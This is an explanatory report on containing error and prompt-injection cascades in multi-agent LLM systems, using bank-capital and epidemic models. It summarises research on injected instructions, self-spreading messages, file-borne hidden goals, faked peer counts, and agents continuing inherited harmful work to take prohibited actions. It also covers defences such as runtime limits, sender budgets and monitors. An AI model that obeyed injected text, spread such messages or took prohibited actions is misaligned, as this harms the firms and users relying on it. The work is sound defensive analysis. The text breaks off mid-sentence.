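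An agent's failure matches a bank's default less closely. Amini and colleagues treat default as irreversible, whereas an operator can correct or restart a misled agent. This difference does not weaken the guarantee, because recoveries can only make a cascade smaller than the model predicts. The more important difference is that a misled agent keeps working. A failed bank stops paying, but an attacker who controls an agent can use it to contact others that never relied on it. Its out-weight should therefore reflect every agent it can contact. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* similarly compares unused permissions to undrawn credit lines, which bank rules partly count as exposure because they can become loans under stress.

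In-weights are also harder to determine for an agent than for a bank, which can list its borrowers. An agent that reads web pages or incoming mail cannot list everyone who might write to it, and nobody sets limits for those people. In the model, such sources resemble banks with threshold 0, which may have failed before the cascade starts. The network must also include files, because a shared folder that 200 agents read has the out-weight of a hub even though it is not an agent.

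The buffer is the hardest term to match because only one of the several kinds of limit people place on agents works like capital.

### One purchasing agent under three limits

Suppose one of the fifty purchasing agents described earlier has ten other agents watching the market for it. Each of the ten recommends either placing a large order now or waiting.

A tolerance limit sets how many independent sources must be wrong before the agent acts wrongly. If the purchasing agent orders only when at least three of its ten sources recommend it, its threshold against wrong orders is 3. A tolerance limit is the closest match to capital because the agent can receive two wrong recommendations and still act correctly. In the table, each source is assumed to have a 1 per cent chance of recommending an order when the agent should wait, independently of the others.

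| Recommendations required | Chance of a wrong order | Wrong sources needed to block a right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.43% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.011% | 8 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1 |

Tolerance, like capital, has a downside. An agent that waits for all ten recommendations will almost never order wrongly, but a single faulty or hostile source can stop it from ordering at all. If a missed order is as bad as a wrong one, the sensible requirement is 5 or 6 recommendations.

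An outgoing limit caps what the agent may send, spend or change. For example, the purchasing agent may order only from approved suppliers, for at most 50,000 dollars at a time, and may send messages only to the warehouse and accounting agents. These limits don't make the agent harder to mislead, but limiting its messages lowers $d$, the number of agents that each agent can reach. A tolerance limit instead lowers $q$, the share of agents that a single failure can bring down. Either can stop a cascade by meeting the condition $qd < 1$. A sender budget is a stricter outgoing limit that caps the total influence one agent can exert on all its recipients together. The bank rule has no equivalent, because it lets banks borrow from as many lenders as they like.

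The agent's share of a common quota is still 5,000 dollars a day. The quota changes neither $q$ nor $d$, but it limits the sum.

Now suppose an attacker controls three of the ten sources and makes all three recommend an order. The tolerance limit no longer helps, and the agent places the order. The outgoing limit still restricts payment to an approved supplier, and the quota caps the order at 5,000 dollars. The agent also tells the warehouse agent to expect a delivery, and whether that agent goes wrong depends on its own tolerance limit.

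The runtime, the trusted software that runs agents and carries out or refuses their actions, should enforce the limits, because a language model can't be relied on to enforce them itself. A model told to wait for three recommendations may miscount, or skip the count because of a manipulative message.

### Why one message can be enough

Without such enforcement, an agent with ten sources may still have a threshold of 1. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that language models do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. It calls them "inherently confusable" deputies, after an old security problem in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority for the outsider's benefit. If one of the ten reports contains a convincing instruction to order at once and ignore the other nine, and the agent obeys, a single bad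 input has caused it to fail.

Every link to such an agent is contagious. If all agents in a homogeneous network are like this, $q$ is 1, and small failures die out only if each agent has fewer than one recipient on average, which is true of almost no useful network.

Newer models obey injected instructions much less often, so $q$ is better read as the probability that an attack on one recipient succeeds. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of this kind. At 2.0 per cent, an attack would die out if each misled agent reached fewer than 50 others, while at 5.5 per cent the limit would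 be about 18. These limits assume that a misled agent also makes 15 attempts on each recipient and is as skilful as the attackers in the test.

In a separate test, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is too few to show that attacks never succeed, since a true success rate of 2 per cent would produce the same result about 7 per cent of the time. A new kind of attack could also succeed far more often than the tested ones, and could work against every agent that runs on the same model.

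### What thresholds do agents have already?

Researchers have directly measured thresholds for false claims, as opposed to injected instructions. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told a small language model how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and recorded how many acceptances it took before the model became more likely than not to accept it too. For a plausible forecast, the threshold was 3 peers if they were experts and 9.4 (by interpolation) if they were unreliable.

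The model's instructions mattered even more. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted even implausible forecasts from a single peer, while those instructed to be sceptical never accepted any, however many peers agreed. An agent that sceptical is safe from its peers' errors, much as a bank that never lends is safe from defaults, but it learns nothing from its peers.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, varied the number of contacts as well. They told a small open model how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, then asked whether it would share the post. The number of supporters needed to make sharing more likely than not rose less than proportionally with the number of contacts, which is the pattern the capital formula requires. The last column of the table applies that formula with the Brazilian constants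 and the margin for a random 1 per cent shock.

| Contacts | Supporters needed, across four posts | Threshold under the bank formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6–7 | 7 |
| 50 | 9–15 | 11 |
| 152 | 12–18 | 20 |

The resemblance is presumably a coincidence, and the right constants for a network of agents could be quite different. It also makes the agents look more resistant than they are, because a bank never fails below its threshold, while the model sometimes shares a post well below its halfway point. Whether a small cascade grows or dies out depends on how often the model shares a post after only one contact has shared it.

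When one of its three contacts had shared a post, the model shared the post on gun ownership with probability 0.82 and each of the other three posts with probability at most 0.23. If every agent has three contacts, a new sharer can influence the two it did not get the post from. Each sharer would then lead to about 1.64 more sharers for the gun post and at most 0.46 for each of the others. Whether the network is fragile would therefore depend on the message, so a tolerance limit has to be set for the most persuasive content an agent might receive.

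An attacker may also be able to get past an agent's own threshold by faking the count. In both experiments, the model learned the count from a sentence in its prompt. An attacker who can write that sentence can claim that nine peers have agreed without persuading them. A count offers protection only if the runtime does the counting, using messages whose senders it has verified.

### The argument that agents have no capital

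Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that agents have no analogue of capital. In their view, capital works because losses are all measured in the same unit, any dollar of capital can absorb any dollar of loss, and later income can make up for a loss. They think harm from agents meets none of these conditions.

The harms an AI agent causes may have no common unit. In one session, an agent may leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible exchange rate between these harms. Choosing one would only hide a value judgement inside a constant. This is a good objection to any single figure for total harm, but it still allows a separate limit for each kind of harm. Their own model has separate ceilings for financial loss, data exposure and compliance breaches.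 The objection also matters little for stopping a cascade, which requires only a count of the agents that have gone wrong.

The paper argues that safeguards are not interchangeable in absorbing losses. Hours of human review cannot make a payment reversible, and each extra hour achieves less than the one before. In the paper's simulation, which uses illustrative numbers, the first units of review capacity each cut a measure of extreme losses by 4,056 dollars, and the last units by only 589 dollars each.

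This argument is convincing for review and reversal, but less so for confirmations of a single decision. The purchasing agent can use any three of its ten sources if they are independent and equally reliable. Even unequal sources may have a rough exchange rate. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested 27 combinations of plausibility, source reliability and agent disposition, and found that the sum of a separate effect for each factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in thresholds in one model and 80 per cent in a second.

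Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty. Money can replace lost money, but no reserve can make a stolen database secret again. Nagaraj and Lee support this step with a theorem about the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of sessions. If a catastrophic act costs at least $\theta$ and happens in a share $p$ of sessions, that average is at least

$$\theta \,\min\{1,\; p/0.01\}.$$

In their example, $\theta$ is 50,000 dollars and $p$ is about 0.59 per cent, which gives nearly 30,000 dollars, while the ceiling is 2,500 dollars. They conclude that no amount of review or reversibility can bring the figure under the ceiling, so the system must make the act impossible.

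This conclusion depends partly on the explicit assumption that review cannot intercept the catastrophic act. If it could, $p$ would fall and the theorem would no longer apply. In an earlier simulation in the same monograph, review does intercept such acts and lowers $p$ to about 0.066 per cent. The formula then gives 3,300 dollars, which is still too high, but no longer hopelessly so.

However, the formula gives only a lower bound. Nagaraj and Lee's simulated losses imply that a catastrophe costs roughly 250,000 dollars on average, so $p$ would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent to meet the ceiling. Requiring three independent recommendations reduced the purchasing agent's error rate to almost exactly that level. In a system that runs a million sessions a year, 0.01 per cent still means a hundred catastrophes. Nagaraj and Lee are therefore right to insist on prevention for acts that nobody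 can undo, even without their assumption about review.

### Counting failures instead of money

A more general reply is that the theorem about banks uses a threshold model, in which a bank's failure depends only on how many of its debtors have failed. An agent that acts wrongly only when three sources are wrong fits this model as well as a bank does. Detering and colleagues also allow infinite capital, for a bank that can never fail. An agent without permission to delete a database has infinite capital against instructions to delete it, so the model can also represent prevention.

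This reply justifies using thresholds against contagion, but it does not address the harm that each failed agent causes. The theorem guarantees that few agents will fail after a small shock, which is of little use if one of them can wipe out the company's customer records.

The reply also depends on the sources failing independently. Suppose three of the purchasing agent's ten sources take their prices from the same web page, and the page is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Whenever the page is wrong, all three recommendations are wrong, so the chance of a wrong order is at least 1 per cent, almost ninety times the figure in the table. The agent's nominal threshold is 3, but one bad page is enough to make it fail. Sources that share a language model can also fail together.

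The Basel standard on large exposures addresses this problem in banking by requiring a bank to treat connected borrowers as one. The equivalent for agents would be to count the three sources as one confirmation. The purchasing agent's owner can do that only after finding out where the sources get their prices, and the recommendations may not include that information.

### Isolation and narrower permissions

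Confirmation makes an agent harder to mislead by requiring more messages. An owner can also restrict what a single message can do. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey ways of separating an agent from its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the wider environment in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*. Between agents, they want each message to remain "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal".

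For the purchasing agent, this could mean that each source may send only a part number, a price and a choice between "buy" and "wait", and the runtime rejects anything else. This isolation stops a source from injecting instructions. The source can still send false data, such as a made-up price, but the tolerance limit can then handle it. The drawback is that a source cannot report anything the format has no field for, such as a flood at the supplier's factory.

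Shared memory needs similar treatment, because an instruction stored there can reach other agents long after its sender has shut down. Jing and colleagues note that shared memory makes an attack much harder to undo, and they suggest dividing it up. If each agent can read only the parts its task requires, the memory has a lower out-weight.

Narrower permissions leave the agent just as easy to mislead but remove some of the acts it could be misled into. Nagaraj and Lee suggest sending irreversible actions down a separate path with its own authorisation and no agents. The purchasing agent could prepare a large order, for instance, while a person releases the payment. Jing and colleagues point out that a series of tool calls can be unsafe even if each call looks harmless, so permissions for single acts are not enough by themselves. An agent that may spend 5,000 dollars per order can still place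 a hundred orders unless it also has a quota.

An official at the NCSC takes the same approach in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. He advises developers to reduce the risk and impact of injection instead of hoping for a complete fix. He adds that a system may be a poor use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which implies that some tasks should not be given to an agent at all.

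### Basel-style buffers for AI developers

One proposal from 2026 borrows the idea of capital buffers for a different purpose. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, wants to adapt Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, to the models that AI developers use inside their own companies. Developers would score each model in three ways:

- The potential damage if the model is misaligned, which is its effective training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
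- The hours that experts have spent trying to make it misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access.
- The consistency of its safe behaviour under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Worse scores would require larger buffers, such as network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more independent audits.

The aim is to warn governments of risks that build up across the whole sector and to tighten safeguards before those risks cause a crisis. Limits on individual agents would have to work at a much smaller scale, and no theorem connects Mehta's scores to the size of a cascade. Mehta also acknowledges that the analogy with banks is imperfect. Nobody can audit an AI system's capability as they would a balance sheet, and no equivalent of a central bank can make emergency loans once the buffers have failed.

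The scores are also not local in the way that the bank formula is. Mehta measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector, so a developer's score can improve just because a competitor releases a more autonomous model. A separate index, which would tighten requirements when capabilities rise quickly across the sector, might offset this. A moving scale may be reasonable for sector-wide oversight, but a purchasing agent's limits should not loosen because other companies' agents have become more dangerous.

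## Can per-agent limits stop errors and injected instructions from spreading?

Even an agent that requires several confirmations will sometimes act on a false claim. Whether the error then dies out depends on how strongly that agent influences the others. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much influence is safe. In the paper's model, a cap on what each agent sends can be enough to stop a small error from growing, whatever the network's structure.

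### Four states and a growth factor

The model follows one false claim that somebody could check, such as a wrong delivery date. At any time, each agent is in one of four states:

- Susceptible: it has not met the claim and remembers no correction of it.
- Exposed: it has received the claim but has not used it or passed it on.
- Infectious: it uses the claim or passes it on as true.
- Corrected: it rejects the claim and still has the evidence against it.

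An observer can read these states from message logs without guessing what an agent "believes". An exposed agent either adopts the claim and becomes infectious, or rejects it. An infectious agent passes the claim on until something corrects the agent. A corrected agent becomes susceptible again if it loses the evidence, for example when a restart wipes its memory. An agent can also check the facts in advance and go straight from susceptible to corrected.

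For each pair of agents, the model then calculates how many times one misled agent $j$ will mislead agent $i$ on average:

$$K_{ij} = q_i\, L_{ij}, \qquad L_{ij} = T_{ij}/\gamma_j.$$

$T_{ij}$ is the rate at which $j$ sends the claim to $i$ while $j$ is infectious, and $1/\gamma_j$ is the average time $j$ stays infectious. Their product $L_{ij}$ is the average number of times $i$ hears the claim from $j$. The adoption chance $q_i$ is the probability that $i$ accepts the claim on hearing it, taking into account any corrections $i$ remembers. If $j$ sends the claim to $i$ every two hours, stays misled for one hour on average, and $i$ accepts one such claim in three, then $K_{ij}$ is 1/6.

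Together these numbers form the next-generation matrix, a tool from epidemiology. Multiplying it by the list of currently misled agents gives the average number they mislead in turn. Over many rounds, the error changes by a steady factor per round, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Niu and colleagues prove that a small error dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

An error can grow even when agents mislead fewer than one other agent on average, so the average influence per agent can be misleading, although it is easier to calculate. Suppose a coordinator exchanges messages with five workers, and on every link a misled agent has a 50 per cent chance of misleading the other. A misled coordinator misleads 2.5 workers on average, and each of these has a 50 per cent chance of misleading the coordinator again. The error therefore grows by a factor of 1.25 every two rounds,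 or 1.12 per round, even though the six agents mislead an average of only 0.83 others. It grows because it keeps returning to the coordinator, which can spread it to all five workers.

### When every link adds influence

If each link carries a fixed influence $\tau$, an agent becomes more dangerous with every recipient it gains. When all agents have $k$ links and the same adoption chance $q$, the growth factor is $q\tau k$, so fewer links are safer.

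But agents also need links to correct each other's ordinary mistakes. Niu and colleagues model this as a vote in which each agent takes the majority of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. In their example, 32 agents are each right 65 per cent of the time, independently of one another. Reaching their owner's target of 90 per cent accuracy takes 17 votes, so each agent needs 16 links. The table uses the same value of $\tau$ as their example, 0.12, and shows how accuracy and the growth factor change as links are added.

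| Links per agent | Accuracy of the vote | Growth factor, q = 1/6 | q = 1/3 | q = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.5% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 82.8% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 87.1% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 90.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 24 | 94.0% | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| 30 | 95.8% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 |

If the adoption chance is 1/6, the owner can connect every agent to every other agent. If it is 1/3, giving each agent between 16 and 24 links satisfies both requirements. If it is 2/3, no network satisfies both. Distributing the links unevenly cannot help, because a network with two-way links never has a lower growth factor than its average number of links implies.

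With $q$ at 2/3, 12 links per agent are still safe and give 87 per cent accuracy, so the owner loses only three percentage points by staying safe. The assumption that agents answer independently is a bigger problem. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra links improve accuracy less than the table shows but still carry errors.

Niu and colleagues also simulated the 32 agents, with 500 runs for each combination of settings, and counted an outbreak when at least seven agents became infectious. With $q$ at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs at 16 links, where the growth factor was 0.64, and in 19.6 per cent at 30 links, where it was 1.20. In a network this small, then, a growth factor below 1 makes an outbreak unlikely but does not rule it out.

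### A fixed budget for each sender

Now give each agent a sender budget $b$, the average number of times it can pass the claim on while it is misled, counting all its recipients together. An agent with ten recipients reaches each of them $b/10$ times, and an agent with a hundred reaches each of them $b/100$ times. Either way, one misled agent misleads $qb$ others on average. A hundred misled agents mislead $100qb$, wherever they are in the network. Each round therefore multiplies the error by

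$$R = qb,$$

and the links have dropped out of the result. Niu and colleagues prove this for every network in which each agent has at least one recipient, including networks with hubs and one-way links. The formula resembles the condition $qd < 1$, with the budget in place of the number of links, but it no longer requires all agents to have similar numbers of links.

With an adoption chance of 1/3, any budget below 3 keeps the growth factor below 1. The runtime can enforce each agent's budget by watching only that agent's outgoing messages, without a map of the network or an estimate of how heavy its tail is. In this model, a limit on each agent is enough to stop small errors from growing.

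The network still affects how far an outbreak spreads once it starts. In simulations with a budget of 1.8 and an adoption chance of 2/3, the growth factor was 1.2 regardless of the number of links, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 per cent.

The budget covers the whole time an agent is misled, so a daily allowance is not enough by itself. An agent that may send two influential messages a day and stays misled for a week has a budget of 14 messages. If nobody corrects the agent, the allowance only delays the cascade. It would be safer to renew the allowance only after somebody has checked the agent's recent work.

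The theorem also resolves only part of the accuracy conflict. In a vote among 17 agents, each sends its answer to 16 others, far more than three. This fits the budget only if recipients give each message less weight as they receive more. A majority vote partly does this. In the 32-agent example, changing one answer from right to wrong changes the majority in about 9 per cent of cases, because the other 16 answers are rarely split equally. But that still means about 1.5 misled agents among the 16 recipients, which is slightly too many. Later rounds of voting are safer because most answers are right by then, so a single wrong one seldom matters.

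### Limits for unequal agents

Real agents differ in how much they send and how easily they accept a claim, so $qb$ no longer applies. A standard result about matrices still gives a local limit. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries cannot exceed its largest column sum, and it cannot exceed its largest row sum either. In the next-generation matrix, column $j$ lists everyone whom agent $j$ can mislead, and row $i$ lists everyone who can mislead agent $i$. The growth factor therefore stays below 1 if every agent meets the sender-side limit

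$$\sum_i q_i L_{ij} < 1 \quad \text{for every sender } j,$$

or if every agent meets the receiver-side limit

$$q_i \sum_j L_{ij} < 1 \quad \text{for every receiver } i.$$

| | Sender-side limit | Receiver-side limit |
|---|---|---|
| What it caps | How many others one misled agent misleads on average | How often an agent would be misled on average if all its sources were wrong |
| What the owner must know | What the agent sends, how long it may stay misled, and the adoption chances of its recipients | The agent's own adoption chance, what it receives, and how long its sources may stay wrong |
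| Effect on messages from outsiders | None | Caps their influence too |

A sender will rarely know how likely its recipients are to adopt what it sends, especially when they belong to another company. It can instead use a published upper limit on that chance, much as banks would use published constants in the capital formula. The runtime also has to stop an agent from getting a fresh budget by starting copies of itself.

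The receiver-side limit needs less information about other agents, but it lets one error mislead many agents at once. Suppose 1,000 agents listen only to one coordinator, each with a 90 per cent chance of adopting its errors, and the coordinator's total incoming influence is also 0.9. Every agent meets the receiver-side limit and the growth factor is 0.9, but a single error by the coordinator immediately misleads 900 agents on average. The sender-side limit prevents this. If no agent misleads more than 0.9 others on average, one error leads to at most $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$ misled agents on average, including the original one, however large the network is.

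All agents have to apply the limit on the same side, either to what they send or to what they accept. Suppose company A limits what its agents send, while company B limits what its agents accept. Neither limit covers messages from B to A. If each misled agent at A misleads an average of 0.5 agents at B, and each misled agent at B misleads four at A, the error doubles every two rounds even though both companies comply.

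These limits are much stricter than the capital formula for banks. For a bank, the receiver-side limit means lending less to other banks than it has in capital. With loans of equal size, the required buffer then grows in proportion to the number of borrowers, whereas under the capital formula it grows roughly with the square root of that number. But the matrix bound holds for any arrangement of links, including one that an attacker has chosen, because it does not assume that links are random.

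### The grok-4.3 experiment

Niu and colleagues also tested extra links on six copies of the language model grok-4.3. Each task was a fictional question with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The researchers made one agent spread the wrong answer, which its neighbours saw with a stated reliability of 0.80. They ran 36 tasks on each of three networks and let the error spread to the end in 12 of those tasks.

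| Links per agent | Neighbours misled in the first round | Share of neighbours misled | Share of the other five agents misled by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The first-round results exactly match the case of fixed influence per link, but this follows from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model acted on the stated reliabilities. It adopted the wrong answer if its own source's reliability was below 0.80, answered "unsure" if it was exactly 0.80, and otherwise kept its own answer. Two of the six private sources were below 0.80, at 0.74 and 0.78, so on average one neighbour in three adopted the error. The final damage levelled off because no more agents were left to adopt the error.

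The experiment therefore shows the effect of extra links when the chance of adoption is fixed. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how readily the model would believe another agent's mistake without reliability labels. It also does not test a sender budget, because every link carried a full message in all three networks. The model's perfect compliance is still encouraging, because it suggests that a model can apply an explicit rule about its sources when the stated reliabilities are accurate and nobody is trying to persuade it to abandon the rule.

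### Measurements of ordinary errors

Other 2026 experiments come closer to measuring natural susceptibility. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents built on three different models answer 1,317 factual questions. Over five rounds, the agents saw their neighbours' answers and revised their own, while an attacker interfered with some of the claims. Jamshidi estimated that each false claim led to an average of 0.86 further false claims when the agents were connected in a ring, 1.13 when every agent was connected to every other, and 1.21 in a network with hubs.

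These figures are averages over the agents, not eigenvalues. The coordinator with five workers had an average of 0.83 and its error still grew, so the ring's 0.86 does not prove that the ring was safe. The figures are more useful for seeing how influence depends on the number of links. If each agent in the ring has two neighbours, connecting every agent to all the others gives each one 2.5 times as many sources, but the average rose only 1.3 times. Real agents may therefore fall between a fixed influence per link and a fixed total influence, perhaps because an agent that reads five answers gives less attention to each.

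*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) gives a complete matrix for three copies of a DeepSeek model, so both local limits can be checked. The agents judged each other's work, and Liu measured how far each agent's judgements shifted another's preference for certain ways of answering, such as working step by step.

| Influence of | on A | on B | on C | Total sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.143 | 0.165 | 0.308 |
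| B | 0.208 | – | 0.211 | 0.419 |
| C | 0.178 | 0.304 | – | 0.482 |
| Total received | 0.386 | 0.447 | 0.376 | |

Every total is well below 1, so the agents meet both limits. Yet Liu reports a largest eigenvalue of 1.39 and concludes that preferences would cascade if all three agents influenced each other. The results differ because Liu enters a 1 on the diagonal of the matrix for each agent's influence on itself. This describes a preference that never fades, so any outside influence pushes the eigenvalue above 1. Without the diagonal, it is 0.39. Whether agents lose an acquired preference over time determines which version applies, and this is unclear from the experiment. Much of the measured influence may also be noise. When Liu replaced the judgements with coin flips, the average shift was still 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real judgements.

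Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six widely used multi-agent frameworks. They planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions and recorded which agents relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

In Xie and colleagues' model, a misled agent has a chance $\beta$ of misleading a given recipient in each round and a chance $\delta$ of recovering. The error grows at first if $\beta$ times the largest eigenvalue of the table of links is greater than $\delta$. In their main fits, $\beta$ was between 0.37 and 0.92 and $\delta$ was at most 0.025. With these values, an agent stays misled for at least 40 rounds on average, and the growth condition holds in any network where messages can travel in a loop. In this situation, an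 allowance per round only delays the cascade.

The growth factor is also a poor guide to how errors spread in a small team, as one of their network shapes shows. In a one-way chain, each agent passes its work only to the next. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the largest eigenvalue is zero, but an error can still pass down the whole chain, as it did in at least one of the two chain-shaped frameworks. The sender-side total is more informative. If each agent has a 92 per cent chance of misleading the next, the bound is 12.5 misled agents on average, which is more than most teams have.

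In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks built around a coordinator, an error planted in the coordinator reached all the agents. An error planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of them in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI. A sender budget would have to restrict the coordinator most, but the coordinator's job is to instruct all the workers. Its owner would do better to make it very hard to mislead, for example by letting it accept only claims that have been checked.

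### When an attacker writes the message

A sender budget depends on the chance that a recipient adopts a message, and an attacker can choose messages that raise that chance. Xie and colleagues compared a plainly stated false claim with the same kind of claim presented as company policy or as an urgent security fix. The plain version usually affected the final result in almost none of the runs, but in the worst setting it succeeded in 46.7 per cent. In five of the frameworks, the policy version succeeded in 85 to 100 per cent of runs and the security version in 77 to 100 per cent. In CrewAI, both succeeded in about a third to a half of runs. These rates measure the whole system's output, not adoption by a single recipient, but such a large increase would be hard to explain without a much higher chance of adoption.

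The way a harmful task reaches an agent can also make the agent more likely to carry it out. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents 20 scenarios in which they could take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the agents did so in 0 to 5 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful work and were told to continue, the rate was 40 to 95 per cent. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they were asked directly for the same harmful result, so testing an agent with direct requests can underestimate the risk. Wu and colleagues measured only this one step, not spread across several agents.

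Suppose an owner measures an adoption chance of 5 per cent for ordinary errors and sets a sender budget of 15, giving a growth factor of 0.75. If an attacker's message raises the chance to 40 per cent, the lowest figure for inherited work, the factor becomes 6. At 95 per cent it is about 14. A budget that was safe even at 95 per cent would be about 1, so each agent could influence roughly one other.

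Experiments with messages designed to copy themselves give similarly tight limits. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a simple evolutionary search to develop messages containing a request to carry out an action and pass the request on. Some agents saved the message in a file that becomes part of their instructions at the start of each session. These agents infected 55 per cent of the agents they met next, compared with 17 per cent for agents that saved it elsewhere. The condition $qd < 1$ therefore limits each agent to about two contacts in the first case and about six in the second.

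Files can spread an attack even if agents never send each other messages. In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants only read and wrote files for their own users, who shared some of those files. An assistant that read an infected file adopted its hidden goal in 69 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In groups of 30, each assistant infected early on spread the infection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others.

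Just over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69 per cent of the infections. A sender budget would therefore restrict a few widely read assistants and hardly affect the rest. The budget has to count readers rather than files, because one file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those infections continued long after its author had finished writing it.

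### Setting a budget that survives an attack

The adoption chance should be measured under attack rather than under normal conditions, but the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 test runs to develop a message that spread reliably among assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers abandoned their attack on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and after a comparable number of runs their attack on Luna had been about as weak. A low rate after a short search is therefore weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find such weaknesses. The company's newest models had already mastered the common robustness tests, but its earlier models were highly vulnerable to this attacker.

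Defences can also lower the adoption chance, sometimes with little effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a short warning about self-spreading messages made agents almost immune, even after the researchers tried to evolve messages that would overcome it. Some agents persuaded the infected sender to delete the message. Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the messages at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The warning is promising, but a more determined search, like the one that eventually succeeded against Luna, might still find a way around it.

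A check outside the model doesn't depend on the agent remembering a warning. Xie and colleagues placed software between the agents that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory messages back for correction and can look up uncertain claims. In tests on three frameworks, this kept the final result free of the planted error in 89 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on how much the software checked. The figure was 32 per cent when agents only reviewed their own messages. The strictest setting used about 4.5 times as many tokens per successful task as self-review. Software that detected false claims without blocking them protected only 3 per cent of runs. The method is not purely local, because it keeps a shared record of claims from all the agents.

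An owner who wants to rely on local limits can set a separate limit for each kind of message. Under attack, the chance that a recipient adopts free text may be close to 1, so each agent should be able to send very little of it to agents that might obey it. The runtime can allow many more messages in a fixed format that leaves no room for instructions, depending on how much false data the recipients can tolerate. Files need a limit too, perhaps a maximum number of readers before somebody has to check the contents.

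If the adoption chance is higher than expected, individual agents' records may not reveal it in time. Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, point out that every agent can look harmless while an attack builds across the system. Their software estimates how strongly each agent influences every other through messages, memory, tools and task execution, and checks for sudden changes in that pattern. It could serve as an alarm when local limits fail. But it cannot confirm that agents are within their budgets, because it rescales each agent's influence by the total that the agent sends, which is the quantity a sender budget caps. It also needs data from all the agents, whichever company runs them.

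## Can per-agent limits cap the total damage a fleet of agents does?

When the supplier's price jumps, the fifty purchasing agents described earlier can together exceed their firm's tolerance of 250,000 dollars, even if none of them misleads another. Resilience to cascades cannot prevent this, so the firm has to limit the total damage directly.

### Fifty agents and one price jump

Mohammadi simulated this fleet over 1,000 time steps. Each agent has a 0.05 per cent chance of proposing a purchase in an ordinary step and a 5 per cent chance in each of the 50 steps after the price jump. This gives about 24 purchases in the calm periods and 125 in the burst. The median purchase costs about 15,000 dollars. If the firm has to undo a purchase, it can usually recover part of the money, 75 per cent on average, and only the remainder counts as a loss.

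The simulation compared local limits with a ledger shared by the whole fleet. The local limits capped each agent's spending at 50,000 dollars per purchase and restricted how often it could buy. The ledger charged each purchase against the firm's tolerance before the purchase went through. The local limits allowed every purchase, and the fleet exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, but it never exceeded the tolerance with the ledger.

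| Agents in the fleet | Average loss under local limits, as a multiple of the tolerance | Average loss with the shared ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 1 | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

Under local limits, the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of agents, because each new agent adds its own allowance. The loss the firm can tolerate stays the same. A fleet of ten was safe only because ten agents rarely try to buy enough to exceed that tolerance.

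Stopping the fleet once losses reach the tolerance is simpler than keeping a ledger, but it depends on seeing losses quickly. This emergency stop held losses to 1.03 times the tolerance when information was instant, but with a delay of 50 steps they reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no stop.

### How the ledger works

The ledger handles each purchase in five steps:

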